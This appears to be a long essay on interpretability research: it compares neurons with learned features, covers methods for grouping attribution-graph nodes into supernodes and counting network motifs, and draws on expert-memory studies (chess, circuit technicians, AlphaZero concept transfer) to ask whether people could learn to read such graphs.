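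Connections are harder to interpret when a neuron responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 seemed to respond to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them could have 25. This problem was a large part of why researchers turned to learned features.

Learned features can also hide a pattern. A single concept may be split between several features, so the same mechanism can look different from one prompt to the next. Lindsey and colleagues say their count of recurring mechanisms is therefore a lower limit.

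The Dallas example suggests that at least some patterns survive the change. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a similar circuit in the neurons of another model, Llama 3.1 8B. Small groups of neurons handled individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing their activity changed the answer. *ADAG* (2026) also shows the circuit with groups of neurons from the same model. The pattern therefore appeared in two models and with two kinds of node, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn it. But the nodes in both versions are groups, so a reader would have to find the groups before seeing the pattern.

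Arora and colleagues also showed that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of learned features. They tested the model on sentence openings such as "The parents", which it should continue with "are" rather than "is". With about 200 neurons working normally and the rest held at their average activity, the model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the outputs of the MLP blocks, where the neurons' activities are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

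These 200 neurons worked for many sentences, but this may not conflict with Li and Subramani's result. The sentences in each set were all built the same way, and Li and Subramani's circuits were about a hundred times larger. A small core of important neurons could recur in every example and still make up only a few per cent of a circuit that size.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. These estimates are preliminary and depend on how much weak activity one includes and what counts as a single job.

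Cammarata also withdraws one of the original motifs. *Zoom In* had described a circuit in which a car detector passed its information to several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and thought the network was saving neurons by storing the car feature among them, where later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron recovers it, and nobody seems to have published a second circuit of this kind. Researchers had named the pattern and inferred its function from one example, and they were wrong about the function. Anyone who had learned to see superposition in such a circuit would have been misled, as an engineer would be who mistook two badly placed gates for a flip-flop.

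Cammarata instead proposes a motif called recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new functions from its existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is common, a reader may be able to understand a neuron with seemingly unrelated functions by learning how they developed.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron always adds the same pattern of numbers, multiplied by its activity. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" for two inputs that look unrelated, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel.

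Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Each fact was usually spread over many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to it. A fact is therefore more likely to appear in a graph as a group of understandable nodes than as one node.

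Context still matters, as it does for the resistor that can be either a load or a current source. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) identifies a neuron's roles from the neurons that activate it and those that use its output. In the model studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had one role or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

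Neurons have a practical advantage for someone learning to read graphs, because they don't change unless the model does. Learned features come from a second model, and retraining that model can produce a different set. A reader who had spent months learning patterns of features might then find that many of those patterns no longer existed.

However, a graph can be large even if each of its neurons is easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Readers of larger models' graphs would therefore have more neurons to group.

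## Grouping and counting nodes in attribution graphs

A pruned attribution graph still has too many nodes for a person to follow one by one, so researchers merge nodes that seem to have the same function into supernodes. In the Dallas graph, several features respond to Texas or to places in it, and a reader can treat them as a single node labelled "Texas". Supernodes make the graph smaller, much as chunks leave a technician with less to remember, but readers form supernodes differently from how technicians form chunks.

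### What the reader has to do

Software shrinks an attribution graph before people read it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs don't fit well in a computer's memory. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps 4,096 features, then finds the smallest graph that retains 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence.

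The reader then works out what each remaining feature does, usually from the passages that activate it strongly and the next words it makes more or less likely. Many readers start at the output and work backwards.

Grouping nodes is slow because the reader has to interpret each feature, and some are misleading. One feature in the Dallas graph responds to the word "capital", but mainly in passages about loans and investment. Another might represent Austin itself or make the model say "Austin" next, and these two roles belong in different groups. The right size for a group also depends on the prompt. A reader of the Dallas graph might merge the neighbouring states but keep Texas separate, because the answer depends on it. At ten seconds per feature, a first look at 585 nodes would take more than an hour and a half, which fits the estimate of one to two hours for a whole graph.

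People deal with this partly by leaving most of the graph ungrouped. In 15 graphs that Patel and colleagues used for comparison, human annotators had grouped an average of 33.7 features per graph into 6.6 supernodes, about five features in each.

### Letting a language model do the grouping

Patel and colleagues automated the work with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI language model, in three steps:

1. The model writes a short description of each feature, based on five passages that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses.
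2. It sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, leaving out any that seem irrelevant to the prompt. It then goes through the rest, 50 at a time, and adds them to these groups where they fit.
3. It checks the result, merging groups that mean the same thing and moving features that are in the wrong place.

This costs 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and about 61 cents for one with 585. When the program could use every feature in the graph, it grouped about 208 of them, but into only 8.3 supernodes. Most of the extra features went into existing groups.

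To compare the program's groups with the human ones, Patel and colleagues gave a language model ten features and a description of a group, and asked which feature belonged to the group. The model chose correctly 67% of the time for the human groups, 83% for the program's groups when the program worked with the top 100 features, and 22% for random groups. In another test, the model picked out passages that activate a group's features, and it scored 82% for both the human groups and the program's.

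The program had an advantage in the first test because it formed its groups from feature descriptions like those in the test. People may also have grouped features by their place in the graph or their connections, which neither test covers.

A more demanding test used 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about other countries. The program produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

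The program did much worse on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two paths, one for exact single-digit sums and one for the approximate size of the result. Patel and colleagues ran the program on about 200 additions and got 1,885 supernodes, but only 12 had labels that named an arithmetic mechanism. About two-thirds of the labels just described symbols in the prompt, such as a digit or a plus sign, and most of the others described a number to output.

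Yet in a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the test of picking the right feature. They were consistent but didn't explain the addition. Similarly, someone could correctly sort the symbols in a schematic into resistors, capacitors and diodes without finding the rectifier. Patel and colleagues note that their program ignores the features' positions and connections, which may be why it missed the two paths.

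Rough labels can still help researchers decide which graphs to read. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia text, had another language model rate how interesting they were, and examined ten by hand, two of which seemed worthwhile. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river.

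### Grouping by effects and by test prompts

*ADAG* uses the information about connections that Patel and colleagues leave out. For each feature, in this case a neuron, it calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the feature's activity, and how much the feature contributed to each likely output. It then compares every pair of features on both. If *a* is the similarity of their inputs and *c* the similarity of their outputs, with negative values set to zero, the overall similarity is

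*s* = 2*ac*/(*a* + *c*).

Two features with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Two features that push the output in opposite directions score zero. Features that respond to the same words but have opposite effects therefore tend to end up in different groups.

The program averages these scores over a set of related prompts and divides the features into clusters. Researchers choose the number of clusters by hand, and they used 64 for the questions about capitals. Suppressing the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Suppressing a cluster for names of capitals made the model answer "Texas". Most clusters had little effect when suppressed on their own.

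*ADAG* also labels the clusters automatically. It tests the labelling on eight groups that people had already made, measuring how well a language model could predict a group's inputs and outputs from its label. For inputs, predictions from the automatic labels and from an expert's labels correlated about equally well with the real values (0.77 and 0.78). For outputs, the automatic labels did better (0.81 against 0.65). But the program had 20 attempts at each label and kept the best, and the comparison involved only one expert.

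Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, get their evidence by testing each feature on new prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes a few short sentences about them. Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles, based on where in these sentences it is active:

- It responds to one particular word, such as "Texas".
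- It responds to a small family of related words.
- It is active across much of the sentence, and seems to represent a relationship or context.
- It is active on words like "is" or "the" just before a meaningful word, and seems to promote that word.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. One feature in the Dallas graph looked like a detector for the word "is", but in the new sentences it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules labelled it as promoting "capital". Because the rules are fixed, a researcher can check why a feature is in its group.

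For the Dallas prompt, this method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, while a person had put 21 into five. Birardi and Paulo tested both groupings by suppressing the features for another state and its capital and amplifying those for Dallas, Texas or Austin. The model switched its answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. It never switched when they used random features. The person's 21 features evidently included most of what mattered for the answer.

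The method did less well on some other subjects. Swaps succeeded for 73% of all pairs of states and 78% of pairs of book characters, but only 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names. Swaps using random features succeeded in at most 8% of cases. The scoring was lenient for both the method and the random features, since a pair counted as a success if any of several versions of the swap worked.

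The three methods used different models or kinds of feature, so their results don't show which is best. *ADAG* and probe prompting both examine how features behave in relevant contexts, but *ADAG* needs a set of similar prompts and probe prompting needs extra sentences for each graph. Patel and colleagues' method is simpler, but it depends heavily on descriptions written from unrelated text.

The program also left out more nodes when Patel and colleagues applied it to neurons. On the questions about capitals, it grouped 60% of learned features but only 22% of neurons. They take this as a sign that many neurons don't represent a clear concept, which seems at odds with the evidence that most neurons have one main job. However, the program also leaves out nodes that are clear but irrelevant, and the neuron graphs probably included more of these because they were over three times as large.

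### Supernodes and chunks

A technician reading a schematic recognises a rectifier within seconds because they have seen rectifiers in earlier drawings. Reducing an attribution graph's hundreds of nodes to seven or eight groups looks similar, but the annotator has to examine the features in that graph, decide which belong together for that prompt, and name each group. The groups make that graph easier to read, but don't necessarily help with the next one.

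Supernodes also differ from functional units in that their features all do much the same job, like parallel resistors that a physics lecturer replaces with a single one. The capacitors and coil in a filter do different jobs, and only work as a filter when connected in the right way. A supernode is therefore more like one symbol in a schematic. The closest equivalent to a functional unit would be several connected supernodes, such as the path from a city to its state to the capital.

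Some supernodes could still become familiar. *ADAG* uses the same 64 clusters for all its questions about capitals, so a person who learned them could use them in many graphs. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, the features for toxicity and sentiment recurred most reliably, and a few of them responded to particular words. Features for reasoning, which are spread more widely through the model, recurred less reliably. A reader might learn to recognise the toxicity features on sight, but probably not those for reasoning.

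People who have annotated dozens of graphs may also learn what kinds of groups to expect, such as one that promotes the answer. Nobody appears to have tested whether, with practice, annotators get faster or agree more about the groups. If programs take over the grouping, readers will get less of the kind of practice through which technicians learn their chunks.

### Counting small patterns

Supernodes depend on what the features mean. Researchers can also look for recurring arrangements without knowing what any node means, by counting patterns of connections. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, did this for networks of genes, nerve cells, predators and prey, web pages and electronic components. Their method for finding statistical motifs has three steps:

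1. Count every small pattern in the network. With directed edges, there are 13 ways to connect three nodes and 199 ways to connect four.
2. Make random networks for comparison by repeatedly swapping the ends of two edges, so that A → B and C → D become A → D and C → B. Each node keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing edges, but the larger patterns break up.
3. Compare the real count with the random ones by calculating a Z-score:

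*Z* = (*N*real − *N*rand)/SD.

*N*real is the count in the real network, *N*rand is the average count in the random networks, and SD is the standard deviation of the random counts, a measure of how much they vary. The two routes from Dallas to "Austin" form a pattern called a feedforward loop, which appears 40 times in the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli*. The random networks have about 7, with a standard deviation of 3, so *Z* is about 11 using these rounded figures, or 10 using the unrounded ones.

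Besides a high Z-score, Milo and colleagues required that a pattern be at least 10% more common in the real network than in the random ones, and that it appear at least four times with completely different nodes. They also required that fewer than 1% of the random networks contain it as often as the real one did.

The electronic networks were digital circuits from a standard test collection, with logic gates and flip-flops as nodes. Five were forward-logic chips, in which feedforward loops were very common. One chip had 424 of these loops, compared with about two in the random networks. Three other circuits were digital fractional multipliers, which instead had feedback loops of three nodes connected in a circle. The motifs therefore separated the circuits by function, although the counting program wasn't given any circuit's function.

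This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find functional units by counting, but a technician might not recognise every statistical motif. The power supply described earlier has only one bridge rectifier, so the rectifier wouldn't meet the requirement to appear four times. Milo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss important patterns that are infrequent.

A high Z-score is also a poor measure of how important a pattern is. The three multipliers had 122, 252 and 512 nodes, and contained 10, 20 and 40 of the three-node feedback loops. The loops were about equally common for the size of each circuit, but the Z-score rose from 9 to 38 because a larger network gives stronger evidence that the pattern isn't there by chance.

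### Same wiring, different jobs

Even a motif that is clearly more common than chance would predict may not have a fixed function. In *Network motifs*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) studied the bi-fan, in which two nodes each connect to the same two others. Milo and colleagues had found it in networks of genes, networks of nerve cells and electronic circuits. Ingram and colleagues simulated five versions, based on groups of genes in baker's yeast, and gave them the same inputs.

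The results differed widely. One version passed its two inputs through as outputs. Another switched on its output only when both inputs were present, like an AND gate, and a third did so when either was present, like an OR gate. The AND and OR versions had connections in the same directions, and every input encouraged the output. They differed only in whether the gene needed both inputs at once. Ingram and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell what a motif does from its connections alone.

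De Kleer's resistor poses a similar problem because it can be a load or a current source, but a reader can tell which from its position in the wiring. The bi-fan is harder to interpret because even the motif's complete wiring doesn't determine its function.

Ten years later, Ahnert and Fink replied that structure does determine something. *Form and function in gene regulatory networks* (Ahnert and Fink, 2016) examines all 104 distinct three-node patterns, including those in which a node influences itself. Each node could be on or off. Ahnert and Fink tried every possible rule for how a node's inputs might control it, then looked at how each network behaved over time.

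A feedforward loop settled into one fixed state whatever the rules. A three-node feedback loop did the same under some rules, but under others it repeated a cycle of two, three or six states. The pattern of connections therefore limits which kinds of behaviour are possible. Ahnert and Fink don't dispute that one motif can produce many outputs, so their reply answers only part of the objection.

It offers little help with attribution graphs, though this is an inference. Influence in these graphs runs only from earlier parts of the computation to later ones, so they contain no feedback loops, and Ahnert and Fink's main distinction doesn't arise. The objection does apply directly. An attribution graph gives the strength and sign of each influence as well as the wiring, but only for one prompt.

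Suppose two features contribute 3 and 4 to a third feature, which becomes active when its total input passes a threshold. If the threshold is 5, the third feature needs both inputs, like an AND gate. If the threshold is 2, either is enough. The third feature is active in both cases, and the edges leading to it look the same. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to suppress one input at a time or find prompts that activate only one of them.

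A function that is well established in biology may not carry over to attribution graphs either. Milo and colleagues suggest that a feedforward loop in a cell could respond only to lasting signals. In an attribution graph, each node's activity is a single number with no duration, so a loop can't separate lasting signals from brief ones.

### A pattern found in every graph

No research paper appears to report how often each motif occurs in attribution graphs, but circuit-motifs, a program by Michael J. Kenney, can count them. The program, described in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), works on graphs from Neuronpedia, a website where researchers create and share them. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), which argues for applying methods from brain research to language models, lists motif counts among the ideas that still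 need testing.

For a fair comparison, *A Path Already Walked* recommends random graphs that keep the order of the model's layers and the density of connections between nodes. If researchers swapped edges freely, many random graphs would contain feedback loops and connections that run backwards. The real graph's lack of feedback would then seem significant, even though it could never have had any.

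Removing the loops afterwards can inflate the real network's Z-scores. *People, Places & Things* (2026) counts motifs in networks of research projects, and removes citation cycles from both the real and the random networks. The random networks may have more cycles and so lose more edges, which would lower the motif counts that the real network is compared against. The study therefore treats its Z-scores as rough indications of size.

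The one-way flow of influence in an attribution graph also means that any three nodes that are all connected to one another must form a feedforward loop, because no path leads back to its start. A high count of these loops shows that the nodes are closely connected, but not that the pattern has a special function in the model.

An attribution graph may also contain far too many feedforward loops to read. A graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 edges has about 45% of all possible connections. If the edges were scattered at random, it would contain nearly 400,000 feedforward loops. A reader who had learned the pattern would find it almost everywhere and would still have to work out which loops affected the model's answer.

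A pattern that appears in every graph can't help a reader tell one computation from another, but it could still help them read each graph, as recognising the rectifier helps with almost any power supply. The rectifier has a known function and occupies one place in the drawing, so a reader who recognises it knows what that part does and where to look next. The term "feedforward loop", however, describes only the connections, and it becomes more useful once the reader knows what the nodes represent and whether the two routes support or oppose each other.

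Differences between graphs may be more informative than their similarities. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a program to predict whether each step in a model's written reasoning is correct, using measurements of the structure of that step's attribution graph. The idea is that different kinds of mistake leave different traces in the graph. Such a program could warn a reader that a step may be wrong, but the reader would still have to find the mistake.

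Counting patterns after merging features into supernodes would probably make more sense for human readers. Eight supernodes contain only 56 possible sets of three, and each node already has a label. But the counts would depend on the grouping. Someone who merged the Dallas and Texas features, as *ADAG* did in one of its clusters, would lose the loop between Dallas, Texas and Austin. Researchers would therefore need to settle on grouping rules before counting, or differences between graphs might only reflect differences between annotators.

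## Would learned motifs let researchers read larger graphs?

If researchers agreed on a set of motifs, people who learned to recognise them would have fewer separate things to keep track of in a graph. The gain would depend on how much of the graph the motifs cover and how big each motif is.

### A rough estimate of the gain

Let *N* be the number of nodes in a graph, *m* the average number of nodes in a motif, and *c* the coverage, which is the share of nodes that belong to motifs the reader knows. The reader has to take the remaining *N*(1 − *c*) nodes one at a time. The covered nodes form *Nc*/*m* motifs, each of which counts as one item. The total is

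items = *N*(1 − *c* + *c*/*m*).

The table shows this example calculation for two graphs. The graph sizes are those Patel and colleagues worked with, but the coverage and motif-size values are invented because nobody has measured either.

| Nodes | Coverage | Nodes per motif | Single nodes left | Motifs | Items in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60% | 4 | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| 585 | 90% | 5 | about 59 | about 105 | about 164 |

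Knowing the motifs cuts the number of items in the smaller graph by a little under half. In the larger graph, it cuts the number by a factor of 3.6 but still leaves the reader with twice as many items as the smaller graph has nodes.

Bigger motifs help only up to a point, because the reader must still read the uncovered nodes one by one. If motifs of *m* nodes each cover a fraction *c* of the graph's *N* nodes, the reader's gain is *N* divided by the number of items, or 1/(1 − *c* + *c*/*m*). This is always less than 1/(1 − *c*), so the gain stays below 2.5 with 60% coverage and below 10 with 90%.

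For motifs to reduce the larger graph to 80 items, the average motif would need about 25 nodes at 90% coverage, or about 11 at 95%. Chess players learn patterns of this size. Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, say that a template typically holds about ten pieces and sometimes more than 20. But players need years of practice to learn them.

The formula leaves out the connections between motifs. Even with influence running in only one direction, 164 items can have up to 13,366 connections.

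The count also assumes that no node belongs to two motifs. If each motif in the smaller graph shared a node with the next one, it would take about 16 motifs to cover the same 48 nodes, and the total would rise from 44 items to 48. Nesting motifs inside bigger patterns would lower the total. If the 105 motifs in the larger graph combined into patterns of five motifs each, there would be 21 patterns, and the total would fall to about 80.

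Finding a motif also takes time, and a motif counts as one item only if the reader can treat it as a black box. Finally, the formula weights all nodes equally. If a reader could safely skip most of the uncovered nodes, the gain would be larger than the formula predicts. But the uncovered nodes might be the ones that distinguish this computation from others, in which case high coverage would be misleading.

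### Constraints that experts know

In 1998 Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang proposed the constraint attunement hypothesis, a theory of when experts should remember more than novices. A constraint is a relationship that the material obeys, such as the rule that a bishop moves diagonally. According to the theory, experts can have an advantage if the material obeys constraints that matter for their goals, and if they know those constraints and pay attention to them. The advantage can be larger when there are more constraints, and there should be no advantage on completely random material.

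The idea goes back to an experiment with a simulated plant in *Memory recall in a process control system* (Vicente, 1992). Pumps and valves fed water into two heated reservoirs. The experts were 12 graduate students in engineering, and the novices were 12 graduate students with no background in science or engineering. Both groups watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds at a time and then estimated the final values of 34 variables, such as flows and temperatures.

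The plant worked normally in some runs and had one fault, such as a leak or a blocked valve, in others. Vicente made the random runs by combining readings from different runs, so that together the readings violated the laws of physics.

In this plant, for example, the water entering a reservoir equals the sum of the flows from the two pumps. Someone who knows this can remember two of the values and work out the third. A fault breaks only one or two such relationships. The experts' estimates were closer than the novices' by 5.3% of the scale in normal runs, 3.0% in runs with a fault and 1.7% in random runs. Vicente attributes the small advantage in random runs to relationships that survived the mixing, but adds that the experts may simply have had better memories.

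Vicente also uses the theory to explain an odd result from a 1988 experiment by Myles-Worsley and colleagues. People with more expertise in reading X-rays were better at recognising abnormal X-rays they had seen before, but worse at recognising normal ones. They read X-rays to find abnormalities, so they had apparently learned to ignore everything else. People trained to find particular motifs might likewise take in less of the rest of a graph.

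The chunking theorists Simon and Gobet (2000) replied in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall* that de Groot had already recognised in the 1940s that players learn the patterns that matter for playing well. They also objected that Vicente and Wang's theory predicts only who will do better, whereas their own computer models predict by how much. In their view, Vicente and Wang had to decide separately for each task which constraints counted. *How experts' adaptations to representative task demands account for the expertise effect* (Ericsson et al., 2000) defended a different theory of expert memory against Vicente and Wang's criticisms.

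Vicente (2000), in *Revisiting the Constraint Attunement Hypothesis*, answered that the hypothesis is the only theory of expert recall that describes the environment at several levels. In chess, these levels run from the pieces on the board through legal moves, tactics and strategy to the aim of winning. Vicente suggested combining the theories. This seems sensible, because the constraint attunement hypothesis describes what there is to learn and the other theories describe how people learn it.

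Simon and Gobet's chunking explanation is less convincing for the plant than for chess. They say that a chunking model would learn patterns of readings and recognise how far each run departed from normal. But the experts, who knew physics, didn't know this plant, and they had only one practice session with each display before the runs that counted. They had little opportunity to learn such patterns.

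In chess, the evidence favoured the chunking theorists. When Gobet and Waters randomised both the pieces and their squares, stronger players still recalled slightly more pieces, which the chunking model CHREST had predicted and Vicente and Wang's theory had ruled out. A grandmaster recalled about 1.25 more pieces than an average club player, while CHREST had predicted 1.5.

Another result from the same experiment may matter more for neural networks. Gobet and Waters also took real positions and randomised a third of the pieces. Grandmasters recalled only 28% of the pieces in these positions, compared with 84% in fully real ones. CHREST had predicted 53%. Part of the drop may have come from the players' strategy, because some said they had concentrated on a small area of any board that wasn't from a game. Still, if graph readers reacted in the same way, knowing the motifs in two-thirds of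 a graph would give them much less than two-thirds of the benefit of knowing them all.

### Designed circuits and trained networks

A working circuit obeys many constraints that technicians learn in their courses. For example, the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out, and a rectifier needs an alternating-current source before it and usually has a filter after it. These constraints hold in almost any schematic but not in a random drawing, so Vicente and Wang's theory fits Egan and Schwartz's results.

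We can only infer what the theory implies for attribution graphs. Some constraints, such as the one-way flow of influence, come from how researchers make the graphs. A reader can learn this one in a minute, but it holds for every graph and doesn't help explain any particular answer.

The more useful constraints would come from training. A network learns from text full of regularities, and the similar graphs for Dallas and Oakland suggest that some of these produce regular arrangements of features. But nobody designed these arrangements or wrote them down. However long readers practise, they can use only constraints that hold in the graphs, and they can be taught only those that researchers have already found. If there are few such constraints, experienced readers may not be much better than beginners.

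But a display can show some of the constraints, so readers don't have to remember them all. Vicente tested two displays of the plant. One showed only the state of its physical parts, such as the valve settings. The other added functional information, including diagrams of how much water and energy entered and left each reservoir. If more was leaving than entering, the diagram looked like a funnel, wider at the bottom. People were clearly better at judging the state of the plant with the second display.

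The people who judged it best also tended to remember the functional variables better (a correlation of 0.41). The correlation with memory for the physical parts was only 0.20, but with 24 people the difference could be due to chance. Software for attribution graphs could similarly mark whether two paths to the same node support or oppose each other. This might help readers without requiring them to train, and the software would be easier to update when a new model arrives.

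### Training people to recognise patterns

The psychologist Philip Kellman and colleagues developed perceptual learning modules, which train people to recognise patterns. Learners classify many short, varied examples and find out immediately whether they were right. The group has used the method to teach both aircraft instruments and algebra. Seeing many variations helps learners notice what stays the same. Graph readers would need to do this to recognise a motif whose features change from prompt to prompt. The method requires many examples with known answers, which researchers seldom have for attribution graphs.

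In one experiment, researchers tried to teach people patterns found inside a neural network. The network was part of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the network that human players might not know, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

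They represented each idea, or concept, as a list of weights *v* on the activity of one layer of the network. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity along the continuation it preferred (*z*⁺) and along ones it rejected (*z*⁻). They then searched for weights, as many of them zero as possible, that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

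at every step. Such a concept is present at least as strongly in the play that AlphaZero chose as in the play it turned down. They also looked for the reverse, concepts that AlphaZero seemed to avoid.

Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had not yet learned it but could do so from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27% of the rest because human games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's games, leaving fewer than one candidate in 50. Researchers looking for motifs that people can learn might also have to discard most of what they find.

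Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. After solving the puzzles, the grandmasters saw them again with AlphaZero's continuations, then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
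| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore much less certain than reported.

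The study also had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may only have learned to look for strange moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues consider this less likely with such strong players, who look for unusual ideas anyway. They did run the right control on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random AlphaZero positions. The equivalent for the grandmasters would have been a second group that studied unrelated concepts, like the students who learned irrelevant circuits in Kieras's second experiment.

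The result is still encouraging, because the grandmasters seem to have become better at predicting what a network would do after they saw only a few examples. But they were among the best chess players in the world and could fit each new idea into decades of knowledge. People who read attribution graphs have no comparable knowledge to build on. The grandmasters also never saw the network's internal activity, so the experiment doesn't show that people can learn to follow its computation.

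In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in some puzzles but chose a more familiar one.

### When a familiar pattern hides a better one

Psychologists call this kind of problem the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar idea comes to mind first and keeps people from finding a better one. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes experiments that measured it in chess players.

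They showed players a chess position with two ways to win and asked for the shorter one. One was a smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which a knight checkmates a king trapped by its own pieces, and it took five moves. The other was less familiar but took only three. The players all quickly found the smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter. Those who didn't find the three-move win then saw the same position with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of weaker players saw only this second version.

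| Players, from strongest to weakest | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

When the familiar solution was on the board, players did about as well as players rated about 600 points (three standard deviations) lower did when it was absent. With a gap that large, the weaker player would almost never win a game between them.

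Trying to look for alternatives didn't help much. In a second experiment, Bilalić and colleagues tracked the eyes of candidate masters. The players said they were searching for a shorter win, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate. The effect persisted when the smothered mate was removed from the position. Players who had already seen the first version took 78 seconds to find the short win in the second, compared with 37 seconds for players who hadn't seen the first version.

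Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet conclude in *Inflexibility of Experts* that the effect gets weaker as players get stronger. The international masters found the short win more often than the masters did, so the effect doesn't mean that people are better off knowing less. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that all their experts avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. The experts were at risk of missing a better move when the familiar one was good.

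A graph reader could easily end up in that position, though this is an inference from chess. Suppose someone has learned to recognise the path from a city through its state to the capital. They find it in a new graph and stop looking, although a direct path from the city has more effect on the answer. Nothing alerts them to the mistake, because the familiar path is there. Errors would also add up in large graphs. A reader who was right about 95% of motifs would misread about five of the 105 in the earlier example.

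### An experiment on reading graphs

No published study appears to have tested whether people get better at reading attribution graphs with training. In the closest work, Patel and colleagues had a language model rate graphs by how interesting they were, and told it to look for things such as a hidden intermediate concept or several computations running in parallel. These instructions resemble a short list of motifs, but the study can't show what a person would gain from learning them.

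A good experiment would show readers the graph for a prompt and ask them to predict the result of an intervention, such as what the model would output if someone suppressed the Texas features. The choices might be "Austin", the capital of another state, or a word that isn't a capital. Researchers could find the correct answer by running the intervention on the model. Unlike recall or labelling, this task requires people to know how a pattern affects the model's output.

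Some readers would guess well just from knowing American geography. To measure this, readers should also answer some questions with only the prompt and no graph, much as Egan and Schwartz tested technicians on drawings they had never seen.

Participants should understand the basics of language models but have no experience with these graphs. One group would learn one set of motifs, a second would learn a different set, and a third would get no training. Everyone would then take the same test, with graphs that contain motifs from one set or the other. Training on one set would serve as irrelevant training for the other, so differences in difficulty between the sets would affect both trained groups. Training should last several sessions, because a single session may have been too short in Kieras's experiments.

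The test would need four kinds of graph:

- Real graphs of about 80 and 585 nodes, to see whether training helps more with large graphs. They should cover new subjects, so that someone who learned a motif from state capitals might meet it in a question about the founder of a company.
- Real graphs that contain only motifs from the other group's set.
- Scrambled graphs, in which researchers have swapped connections but kept the order of the layers and the number of connections at each node.
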